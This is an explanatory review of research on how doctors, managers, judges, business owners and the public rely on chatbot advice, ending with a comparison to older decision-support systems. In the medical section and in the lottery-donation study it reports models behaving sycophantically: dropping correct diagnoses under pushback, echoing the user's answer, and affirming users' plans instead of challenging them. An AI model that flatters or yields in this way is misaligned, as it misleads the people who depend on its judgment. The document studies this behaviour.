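A made-up example shows what a doctor loses when a model repeats her answer. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the doctor is right 75% of the time and the model 85%, independently of each other. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so agreement is a good reason for confidence. Now suppose the model simply repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases. They agree more often, but are right only 83% of the time when they do. The model also catches only half as many of the doctor's mistakes, though to her it would just seem that the chatbot usually confirmed her view.

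Doctors cannot reliably detect a model's wrong diagnosis by arguing with it. When GPT-4o gave a wrong diagnosis and Lopez and colleagues argued for the right one, it switched every time. But it also abandoned a right diagnosis in 97% of cases when they argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning changed their answers much less often. They gave up only 6% to 7% of their right diagnoses, but accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

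Doctors can reduce the effect of their own misleading opinions on a model by telling it that they are unsure. In tests on three models, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored correct diagnoses that the models had dropped after receiving a misleading opinion. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors ask the more compliant models for an opinion before giving their own. The model's answer may then sway the doctor. Doctors can avoid this by writing down a diagnosis before consulting the model, keeping it out of the chat, and comparing the two afterwards. The CORA study did roughly this, but in Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the chat.

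### How accuracy can rise while resistance falls

The trials seem to conflict, since some find that chatbots help doctors and others that they mislead them. Bokov and colleagues cite reviews from 2026 in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one, though the results varied widely and journals may have favoured positive findings. This is compatible with the planted-error experiments, because average accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong as well as on how doctors respond:

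net gain = (doctor wrong, advice right) × relative AI reliance − (doctor right, advice wrong) × (1 − relative self-reliance)

With CORA's advice, doctors gained about 110 right answers (171 × 0.643) and lost about 17 (48 × 0.354), a net gain of 93. In six other cases, a doctor abandoned a right answer that CORA shared, which reduces the net gain to 87, or 11.8 percentage points of accuracy.

A better model might be wrong in only 12 of the cases where the doctor is right. If the doctors came to trust it and kept their own answer in just 3 of those 12, their resistance to error would fall from 65% to 25%, yet they would accept only 9 wrong answers instead of 17. They would probably also adopt more of its good advice, and their average accuracy would be higher by any measure.

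The doctors may now be badly prepared if the model gets worse, perhaps because of a faulty update or an unusual group of patients. If it went back to making 48 such errors and the doctors kept trusting it, they would accept 36 of them. None of these trials followed the same doctors as their model improved, so how far their resistance would fall is a guess.

### Written cases, volunteers and no patients

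Almost all of these doctors worked from written descriptions. The writer of a case has already chosen which symptoms and test results to include, which is a large part of diagnosis. Everett and colleagues point out that models also learn from texts containing similar case descriptions, so this format may overstate how well they perform. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to practice, because doctors received suggestions while still questioning a simulated patient, and it also found signs of over-reliance. Trials with real patients are needed to show whether the advice improves health.

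The participants were volunteers, and many already liked AI. Before Everett and colleagues' trial began, 91% of the doctors said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. Sceptical doctors might reject more of the advice, both good and bad.

The choice of model also affects the results. The trials by Goh and Everett used versions of GPT-4, and CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. Newer models make fewer mistakes on cases like these, and Lopez and colleagues' results suggest that some are also harder to sway. It is much less clear that doctors have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

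In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, a wrong answer could not harm a patient or get a doctor sued. In a clinic, the fear of harming someone might make doctors check more carefully. But the experiment's software made every doctor rate each cited passage before giving a final answer. A busy doctor in a clinic doesn't have to do this and may not open the sources at all, so resistance to wrong advice in ordinary work could be well below 65%.

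## Experiments with managers, lawyers and the public

The doctors in these trials worked on cases whose answers experts had agreed on in advance. Managers, judges and people with personal problems often ask chatbots about decisions that have no agreed answer, or none until much later. That makes reliance harder to measure, and many experiments outside medicine measure something other than reliance.

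### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each participant saw a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

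| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals | more common | less common |
| Accuracy, compared with first forecast | worse | better |

The first row shows the strongest result. Participants were randomly assigned to a type of consultation, and the two groups began with similar expectations, so the type of consultation probably explains the $7.31 gap between them. That gap does not depend on how Nvidia's shares later performed.

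The accuracy result depends on a single outcome, because all of the roughly 300 participants forecast the same share price on the same day. If both groups started at an average of $130, the ChatGPT users would end up at about $135 and the peer group at about $128. The peer group would be more accurate if the shares ended the month at $125, but the ChatGPT users would be more accurate if the shares ended at $140. Adding more managers would not solve this problem, because researchers would need forecasts for many shares over many months to rank the two sources of advice.

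The experiment also had no group of managers who reconsidered their forecasts alone. Some might have raised their forecasts after a second look at a rising chart, so it's unclear how much of the $5.11 came from ChatGPT. The peer groups also had the advantage of pooling several people's forecasts, which tends to cancel some individual errors even if human judgment is no better than a chatbot's. A fairer comparison would have each manager consult one colleague, one chatbot or nobody.

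Separate research gives some reason to think that ChatGPT contributed to the optimism. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts of returns were too optimistic and extended recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The managers' version of ChatGPT had no live market data, so it could do little except extend Nvidia's past rise. If models do have these biases, they will skew the forecasts of everyone who consults them in the same direction.

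Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat decimals in a forecast, such as $137.42, as a sign of overconfidence, but this is weaker evidence because a manager could have copied the figure from ChatGPT without feeling sure of it. Asking managers for a range they were 90% confident in would have tested overconfidence directly. The researchers' recommendation to consult an AI system first and then debate its answer with colleagues seems sensible, but no group in the experiment did both.

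### Consultants whom GPT-4 misled

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with consultants, in 2023, that did include people who worked without AI. According to BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI*, around 90% of participants did better on a creative task when they had GPT-4, and they did best when they didn't edit its output. On a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, many accepted its misleading answer at face value, and GPT-4 users performed 23% worse than people without it.

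Accepting GPT-4's output therefore helped the consultants on one task and hurt them on the other. To do well on both, they needed to recognize when a task was beyond the model's abilities, which is hard to judge from a fluent answer. Like the trials that planted errors in doctors' advice, this experiment shows how much harm a bad answer can do but not how often bad answers occur. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

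### How much weight forecasters give to AI

None of these results gives a weight of advice, because calculating one requires the number each adviser recommended. Liu and Sinchaisri knew those numbers for their forecasting game because they wrote them. The participants played city managers as a university course assignment. In one task, they used figures from earlier programmes to forecast how many applications a municipal grant would attract.

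The game presented each recommendation as coming from a workplace AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri estimated the weights by finding the weighted average of the first forecast and the advice that best fitted the final forecasts. No live chatbot or expert took part, so the weights measure how people respond to a labelled number without argument or conversation.

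| Advice shown | Own first forecast | Workplace AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace AI only | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Personal AI only | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Human expert only | 0.45 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Both AI systems | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |

The evidence is poor for the table's apparent finding that people trust workplace AI more than a human expert, because each source advised on only two tasks, the tasks differed between sources, and everyone saw them in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 is 0.42 to 0.79.

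The ranking reversed when Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weight of advice for each participant and averaged the results. The human expert came first at 0.44, followed by personal AI at 0.41 and workplace AI at 0.38. The two methods differ because the fitted weights count large disagreements more heavily. If one person starts 100 units from the advice and moves 80 units towards it, while another starts 10 units away and does not move, their average weight of advice is 0.4, but the fitted weight is 0.79. Participants in the game seem to have moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their first guess.

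The last row of the table gives some evidence of what happens when someone who already has an adviser also starts using a chatbot. Participants gave their own judgment a weight of 0.35 with workplace AI alone, and the same weight with both workplace and personal AI. The weight on personal AI came entirely from workplace AI, which fell from 0.65 to 0.37. Liu and Sinchaisri's model assumes that people weight each source by how precise they think it is. If so, the single-source results imply that the weight on participants' own judgment should have fallen to about 0.25. Perhaps people reserve a minimum weight for their own opinion however many advisers they have. In that case, a minister who starts asking a chatbot for advice would mostly be listening less to her civil servants. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

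These weights apply only when people see the advice. In ten later rounds, participants could get the personal AI's recommendation only by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character one. Over the two rounds with the four-character code, 29 participants obtained the advice both times, 28 never did, and only 12 did so once. A similar average in a government department could mean that half the staff consult a chatbot constantly and the other half ignore it.

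Liu and Sinchaisri also worked out how an adviser should respond to a possible second opinion. Suppose a civil servant believes a bypass will cost £140 million and expects a chatbot to estimate £100 million. If the minister averages the two figures she is given, the civil servant can say £180 million and she will arrive at £140 million. But if she never consults the chatbot, she will plan for £180 million. The adviser's problem is therefore worst when he is unsure whether she will consult it. In the game, such adjustments lowered the average error from 30.3 to 24.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the adjustments using the correct answers, which a real adviser would not have.

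### Advisers that stay silent

Executives and officials, unlike students, usually believe they know the subject. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this belief affects people making a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Even so, participants who rated their own expertise highly accepted less of the advice as the session went on.

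For some participants, the AI gave no advice on a random subset of decisions. Those who considered themselves expert then accepted more of the advice they did get, while those with little confidence tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own opinion. If they are right, a confident executive might gradually stop listening to a good chatbot because evaluating its advice is tiring. The opposite could also happen, with a minister no longer checking the answers because they have always been sound. It would be useful to know which is more common among people who use chatbots for months. The participants judged their own expertise, so professionals might behave differently.

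### Lawyers, measured by speed and quality

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool for reviewing debt cases that the creditor wins because the debtor never responded. The tool made reviewers both faster and more accurate, possibly a first for such an experiment on a legal task. In an earlier experiment it describes, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In another, AI highlighting cut the time law students spent on legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The students given summaries may have read the complaints anyway, which would suggest low reliance on the AI.

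Gains in accuracy are welcome, particularly for debtors who might otherwise wrongly lose a case. But these gains do not measure reliance, since accuracy can rise while reviewers accept many wrong suggestions.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the evidence lawyers need to decide how far to rely on these tools does not yet exist, and that trial judges and legal aid clinics should not have to produce it themselves. It cites a survey in which 83% of heads of corporate legal departments could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

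### 1,559 judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with sitting judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes before answering, and cites the passages it finds. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to get JudgeGPT and training in using it, 180 to get JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take only the general course.

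Judges given JudgeGPT with the specific training used it about four times as much as judges given it with the general course. In a district with the median share of these specifically trained judges, the estimates imply about 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. When a language model compared opinions that the same judges wrote before and after the experiment, the results suggested a slight improvement in quality. These are again measures of speed and quality, but from real courts.

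*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that roughly a fifth of the prompts in the judges' chat logs involved substantial delegation, such as asking what the best decision was or having JudgeGPT write an opinion with little input. Training reduced the share of inappropriate delegation. The logs come closer to measuring reliance, but they do not show whether the judges ruled as JudgeGPT suggested.

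Opinions from judges with access also contained more text that detection software classified as AI-generated. Some of JudgeGPT's wording therefore probably reached litigants, but this could also happen if judges used it only to improve their English after deciding a case. The appeal rate is only an indirect check on whether the decisions were right, since litigants may not notice an error or may be unable to afford an appeal.

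Researchers could measure reliance by giving judges invented cases and advice that randomly favoured one side, which would be indefensible with real litigants. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly influenced the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. This suggests what advice a judge might receive, but the study did not test how judges would use it.

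### Two studies of the public that seem to disagree

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice.

In the control group, which talked to GPT-4o about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice. Suggestions about a hobby may be easy to act on, or people may tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence than the headline figure that the personal conversations had an effect of their own. But neither percentage shows what people would have done without the advice, since someone GPT-4o advised to walk more may already have been planning to.

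In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by nearly a standard deviation on each measure.

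The experiment did not detect an effect on how much participants donated. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The £4.60 gap between ChatGPT and no advice was not statistically significant. The published statistics are compatible with ChatGPT having changed donations by anything from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so it may have made people somewhat less generous.

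### What could reconcile them

The most likely explanation is that people can follow advice that doesn't influence them. In Maier and colleagues' chats, 87% of the AI advisers and 47% of the human ones affirmed what the participant was doing, and no AI adviser challenged it outright. Someone who planned to give £30, heard that this was generous, and gave £30 could truthfully say she had followed the advice. If Maier and colleagues had asked Luettgau's question, most of their participants might well have said yes.

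ChatGPT's recommendations also moved towards its users' views. When the researchers asked it directly to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Advice that accommodates a user's view is unlikely to change it much.

Prior opinions probably also matter. The participants who discussed their donation had stated an amount just before the chat, and that amount strongly predicted the final one. Writing it down may itself have made them reluctant to change it. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, many people may have had no answer to defend because they brought problems they had not solved. They were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that some of the advice was new to them.

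A third possible explanation is that the stakes differ, since agreeing to go for more walks is a smaller sacrifice than giving away £50. The evidence for this is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues found that more than 60% of participants reported following advice even when a language model had rated it as high-stakes. But the study did not assign the stakes at random, and most of the problems were fairly minor, so it provides little evidence about what people do when a chatbot tells them to leave a job or a marriage.

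People sometimes reject a chatbot's advice, so the 75.6% should not be generalized to all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when its justification was poor. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful messages before they reached participants, who therefore had less reason than usual to reject the advice.

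High ratings for an AI adviser are therefore a poor guide to how far people will act on its advice. SAP's poll, in which executives said how much they trusted AI, has the same problem. People's willingness to use an AI adviser also depends on its role. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose among three AI advisers for hypothetical tasks and could decline all three. They did so in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

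When the same people chose an adviser for a dilemma, the most common choice (40%) was one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. Maier and colleagues' participants, by contrast, thought advisers that agreed with them were less manipulative. People may like the idea of an adviser that disagrees with them more than they like dealing with one. Maier and colleagues could hardly test this, because outright challenges were so rare. They could test it by instructing ChatGPT to argue for £20 with half the participants and £70 with the rest, then comparing how much the two groups gave.

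## Trials and natural experiments in working practice

In most experiments on AI advice so far, nobody's health or income depended on the answer, but researchers have also studied it in clinics, small businesses and government offices. The most detailed evidence comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya, where an AI adviser improved clinicians' notes but had no clear effect on how patients fared.

### A warning light in Kenyan clinics

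Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda gave its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that sends their patient notes, with names removed, to a language model and returns the model's comments.

In the first version of the system, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. In 62% of them, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice. They made minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

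The reviewers considered 115 of the responses potentially harmful, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of those (58%). They adopted only 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk to the patient. This gap can be explained without assuming that clinicians preferred bad advice. Following the beneficial advice always meant changing a plan. But when the researchers re-examined the most serious harmful responses, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who never read such a response would appear to have followed it. The 58% therefore probably overstates how often AI Consult misled clinicians.

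Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask it for advice. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks everything entered so far and returns a colour, usually within three seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow rings a small bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged.

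### Fewer errors, after some coaching

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the launch of this version of AI Consult. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive it. Independent doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March to mid-April, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

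OpenAI, which supplies the model, paid for the study, recruited the doctors who rated the notes, and employs several of the researchers. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far this could have biased the result. A bigger weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same care.

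The software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, logging the warnings they would have seen. These logs show how often clinicians fix a problem without a warning, which comes unusually close to the counterfactual test. At first the warnings made almost no difference, with between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ending with a red warning unresolved. Penda's managers then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool, and told each of them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

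Some of AI Consult's influence therefore came from the managers. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Ranking people on how often they clear warnings also gives them a reason to comply when they disagree. One clinician complained that the tool kept marking injections red even after a note that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

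### What happened to the patients

Penda's clinics then hosted a trial focused on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. In this cluster-randomised design, each patient belonged to the group of the clinician who treated them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

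| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

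The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It may also have understated the effect of AI Consult. It began four days after the earlier study ended, and the researchers formed new groups, so some clinicians in the new comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid triggering red warnings in the first place, and clinicians would not have forgotten this in four days.

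As in the earlier study, clinicians wrote better notes when they had AI Consult. Reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Many common illnesses clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician does, which could explain why better plans made no measurable difference to patients' health.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Doctors in the laboratory experiments also rejected good advice, but these clinicians were treating real patients, and this time they were offered no extra incentives to follow the advice.

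An average can also hide a few patients who benefited greatly. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her to recognise it, and says she would have missed it "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This is her own account, and nobody can check what she would have done alone. But if she is right, the trial might not have counted the benefit, since a child sent home with a heart defect could easily seem no worse two weeks later.

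### An adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports another field experiment, which measured the financial effects of advice on business owners in Kenya. According to Columbia Business School, the 640 participants ran businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half of them, chosen at random, could question an assistant based on GPT-4 over WhatsApp for about two and a half months. The other half received business training guides, so the experiment compares an AI adviser with written advice rather than with no advice.

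On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit, but the effect differed between businesses that had been doing well before the experiment and those that had not. In the weaker half, owners with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than owners with the guides. In the stronger half, they did about 15% better, although the paper says only that these owners "may have benefited". The evidence for a difference between the two effects is stronger.

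The owners reported the figures themselves. Those who liked having the assistant might have exaggerated their profits, but that would not explain why the weaker group reported lower profits.

The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. Each answer tended to mix generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or buying advertising, with suggestions tailored to the business. Weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic suggestions, and stronger owners on the tailored ones.

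Lowering prices can reduce a shop's profit. Suppose a shop buys shirts for 600 shillings, sells them for 1,000, and sells 100 a month, for a profit of 40,000. If the owner cuts the price to 900, she makes 300 on each shirt and has to sell 134 a month to earn as much as before. An owner who knows that her customers come for the location and would have paid 1,000 anyway will ignore an assistant's suggestion to cut prices. But if she is already struggling, she may not know this, and the assistant cannot tell her unless she mentions the location.

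This explanation is plausible but less certain than the split itself. The researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but not which suggestions they acted on, and owners who cut their prices may have had other troubles. An earlier draft by Otis and colleagues instead attributed the split to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, an explanation the published version rejects.

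If the later explanation is right, the experiment illustrates why a single rate of reliance is a poor measure of whether advice helps. Two owners could each act on five of the same ten suggestions, and one could gain while the other lost. The explanation would also mean that the people who most need advice are the least able to use it safely. David Holtz, one of the researchers, thinks human coaches could help close the gap.

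### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office uses two AI tools in deciding asylum claims, both running on GPT-4o. The first summarizes the transcript of the applicant's interview for the caseworker. The second is a chat window where the caseworker can ask about the department's information on the applicant's country, such as whether members of a certain political party risk arrest there. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing the claim.

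An interview summary can still influence the decision through what it leaves out. For example, an applicant might say in both his interview and his written statement that the police detained him twice. If the summary mentions only one detention, a caseworker who relies on it may conclude that he changed his story.

The Home Office published an evaluation of its pilot in April 2025. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) cites the evaluation's finding that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete enough for the department to remove them from the pilot. It also cites findings that 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries and 5% were not confident in the accuracy of the policy search. If the department removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them, the 23% figure covers only the summaries that remained.

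All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search since July 2025, and the department extended the summaries to all caseworkers from April 2026. Open Rights Group is a campaigning organisation that wants the government to ban AI from immigration decisions, so it had an interest in finding fault. But it based its findings on ministers' letters, answers to MPs' questions and replies to freedom of information requests. It found that:

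- spot checks of the summaries in live use showed a higher error rate than the pilot
- experts at the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July
- the department does not tell applicants when it has used AI to summarise their case

The group also states that the summaries have no quality assurance. This is hard to reconcile with the spot checks, so the group presumably means that nobody routinely checks a summary before a caseworker uses it.

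Checking 0.3% of the summaries could be enough to estimate the error rate if there were enough summaries. With 20,000, only 60 would be checked. If five of those contained errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%, too wide a range to show that the tool had become worse than in the pilot. The checks would also do almost nothing for individual applicants, because at an error rate of 9% they would catch about five of 1,800 faulty summaries.

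The Home Office says the tools assist caseworkers, who still make every decision. This fairly answers the claim that ChatGPT is deciding asylum cases, but it does not address the missing arrest, because a caseworker cannot weigh a fact she has not seen. According to Open Rights Group, the department also refused to release the instructions given to the model or details of staff training and testing.

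None of these figures measures how many claims ended differently because of a summary. Penda could estimate the effect of AI Consult because it first gave the tool to a random half of its staff. The Home Office has no obvious comparison group because the summaries are available to every caseworker. It could have a second caseworker decide a sample of claims from the full transcripts and count how often the two decisions differed, although caseworkers also disagree with one another without AI.

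### When ChatGPT disappears

A trial gives people a chatbot to use in their work, whereas a natural experiment can arise when an accident or a government cuts off a chatbot they already use. If their behaviour changes when they lose access, the chatbot was probably influencing them.

In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used ChatGPT outages to study the tool's effect on the stock market. They found that trading volume fell during outages, and fell further for companies that had just released news. The larger fall for these companies helps rule out some coincidences, because investors have most use for a tool that reads quickly when news is fresh.

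The fall in trading during ChatGPT outages may have other causes. Heavy demand can cause an outage, so outages may cluster at unusual times of day, and a fault that takes down ChatGPT may also affect other services that traders use. Even if losing ChatGPT caused the fall, investors may have been using it to summarise announcements rather than to ask what to buy. Some may have waited an hour and made the same trade. A drop in volume can show that the tool affected when or how much people traded, but not that it changed their minds.

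In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones.

But share prices measure influence only indirectly. Investors may have marked these companies down because they expected more hostile regulation in Italy, even if no manager had yet made a different decision. Comparing financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same companies is a more direct way to study individual judgment, because news about a company reaches both groups. But the ban happened only once, in one country, so anything else that affected Italian analysts that month could be mistaken for the ban's effect. Some Italians also kept using ChatGPT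 by disguising their location, which would make ChatGPT's influence look smaller than it was.

The ban also began when ChatGPT had been public for only four months and few people had built their work around it. A similar ban now could have a much larger effect on people who consult a chatbot all day, or hardly any effect on those who could switch to a rival within a minute. In the second case the data would show little change, even though the advice might still matter.

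## How chatbot advice differs from earlier decision-support systems

Doctors and managers took advice from decision-support systems for decades before ChatGPT. Each system was built to inform a defined kind of decision, and users already ignored good advice and accepted bad advice.

### MYCIN and its rules

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections such as meningitis. It contained several hundred if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. One rule was that if a patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, where 1 means certain. When two rules supported the same conclusion with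 factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so a second rule with a factor of 0.4 would raise 0.7 to 0.82.

MYCIN asked the doctor for the facts its rules needed. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations recorded the steps that had produced the answer, but they could not justify the rules themselves, as William Clancey pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). For example, one rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains growing teeth, but the program did not record that reason.

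Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). Eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing their source. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five faculty specialists. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, so nobody knows whether doctors would have followed it.

### Alerts that doctors click past

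Prescribing software that warns of drug interactions came into ordinary use. When a doctor enters a new drug, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows a warning if its database lists the new drug and one of the others as interacting. Pharmacists and doctors who work for the database's publisher usually decide which interactions to include, and a hospital can choose which warnings to display.

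Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006). Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor may already know about the interaction and be monitoring it. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) judged about half of the overrides it examined to be appropriate, which still leaves many good warnings that doctors ignored.

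Other studies found the opposite problem, overreliance. In *Automation Bias* (2012), a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled several experiments and found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, doctors who made 20 mistakes in 100 cases without help would make about 25 with wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had medical students prescribe with simulated software. When the software failed to warn them of a problem, the students missed more problems than they did without software.

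These results are compatible. A doctor may click past most warnings and still assume that a prescription is safe when no warning appears.

### Budget models and sales forecasts

Managers have long used software that calculates the consequences of their assumptions. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 lamps a month at £20 each, and the manager is considering a price of £22. If she enters a 5% fall in sales into her budget model, monthly revenue rises from £20,000 to £20,900. If she enters a 10% fall, revenue drops to £19,800. She still has to judge which assumption is right, but she can see that the decision depends on it.

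A company's own analysts usually validate such models. They can compare a sales forecast with later sales, but they rarely learn what would have happened at a price the company didn't charge.

Managers often change the forecasts their software produces. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes and colleagues studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help, perhaps because managers made them when they had information the software lacked, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that managers were too optimistic.

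### Point by point

| | MYCIN | Interaction alert | Budget or forecasting model | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Certain infections | Drugs that conflict | Quantities in the model | Almost any question |
| Who starts | Doctor | Software | Manager, or a schedule | Usually the user |
| Output for the same input | Fixed | Fixed until an update | Usually fixed | Often varies |
| Reason given | Rules it applied | Drug pair, often with a source | Formulas and assumptions | Explanation the model writes |
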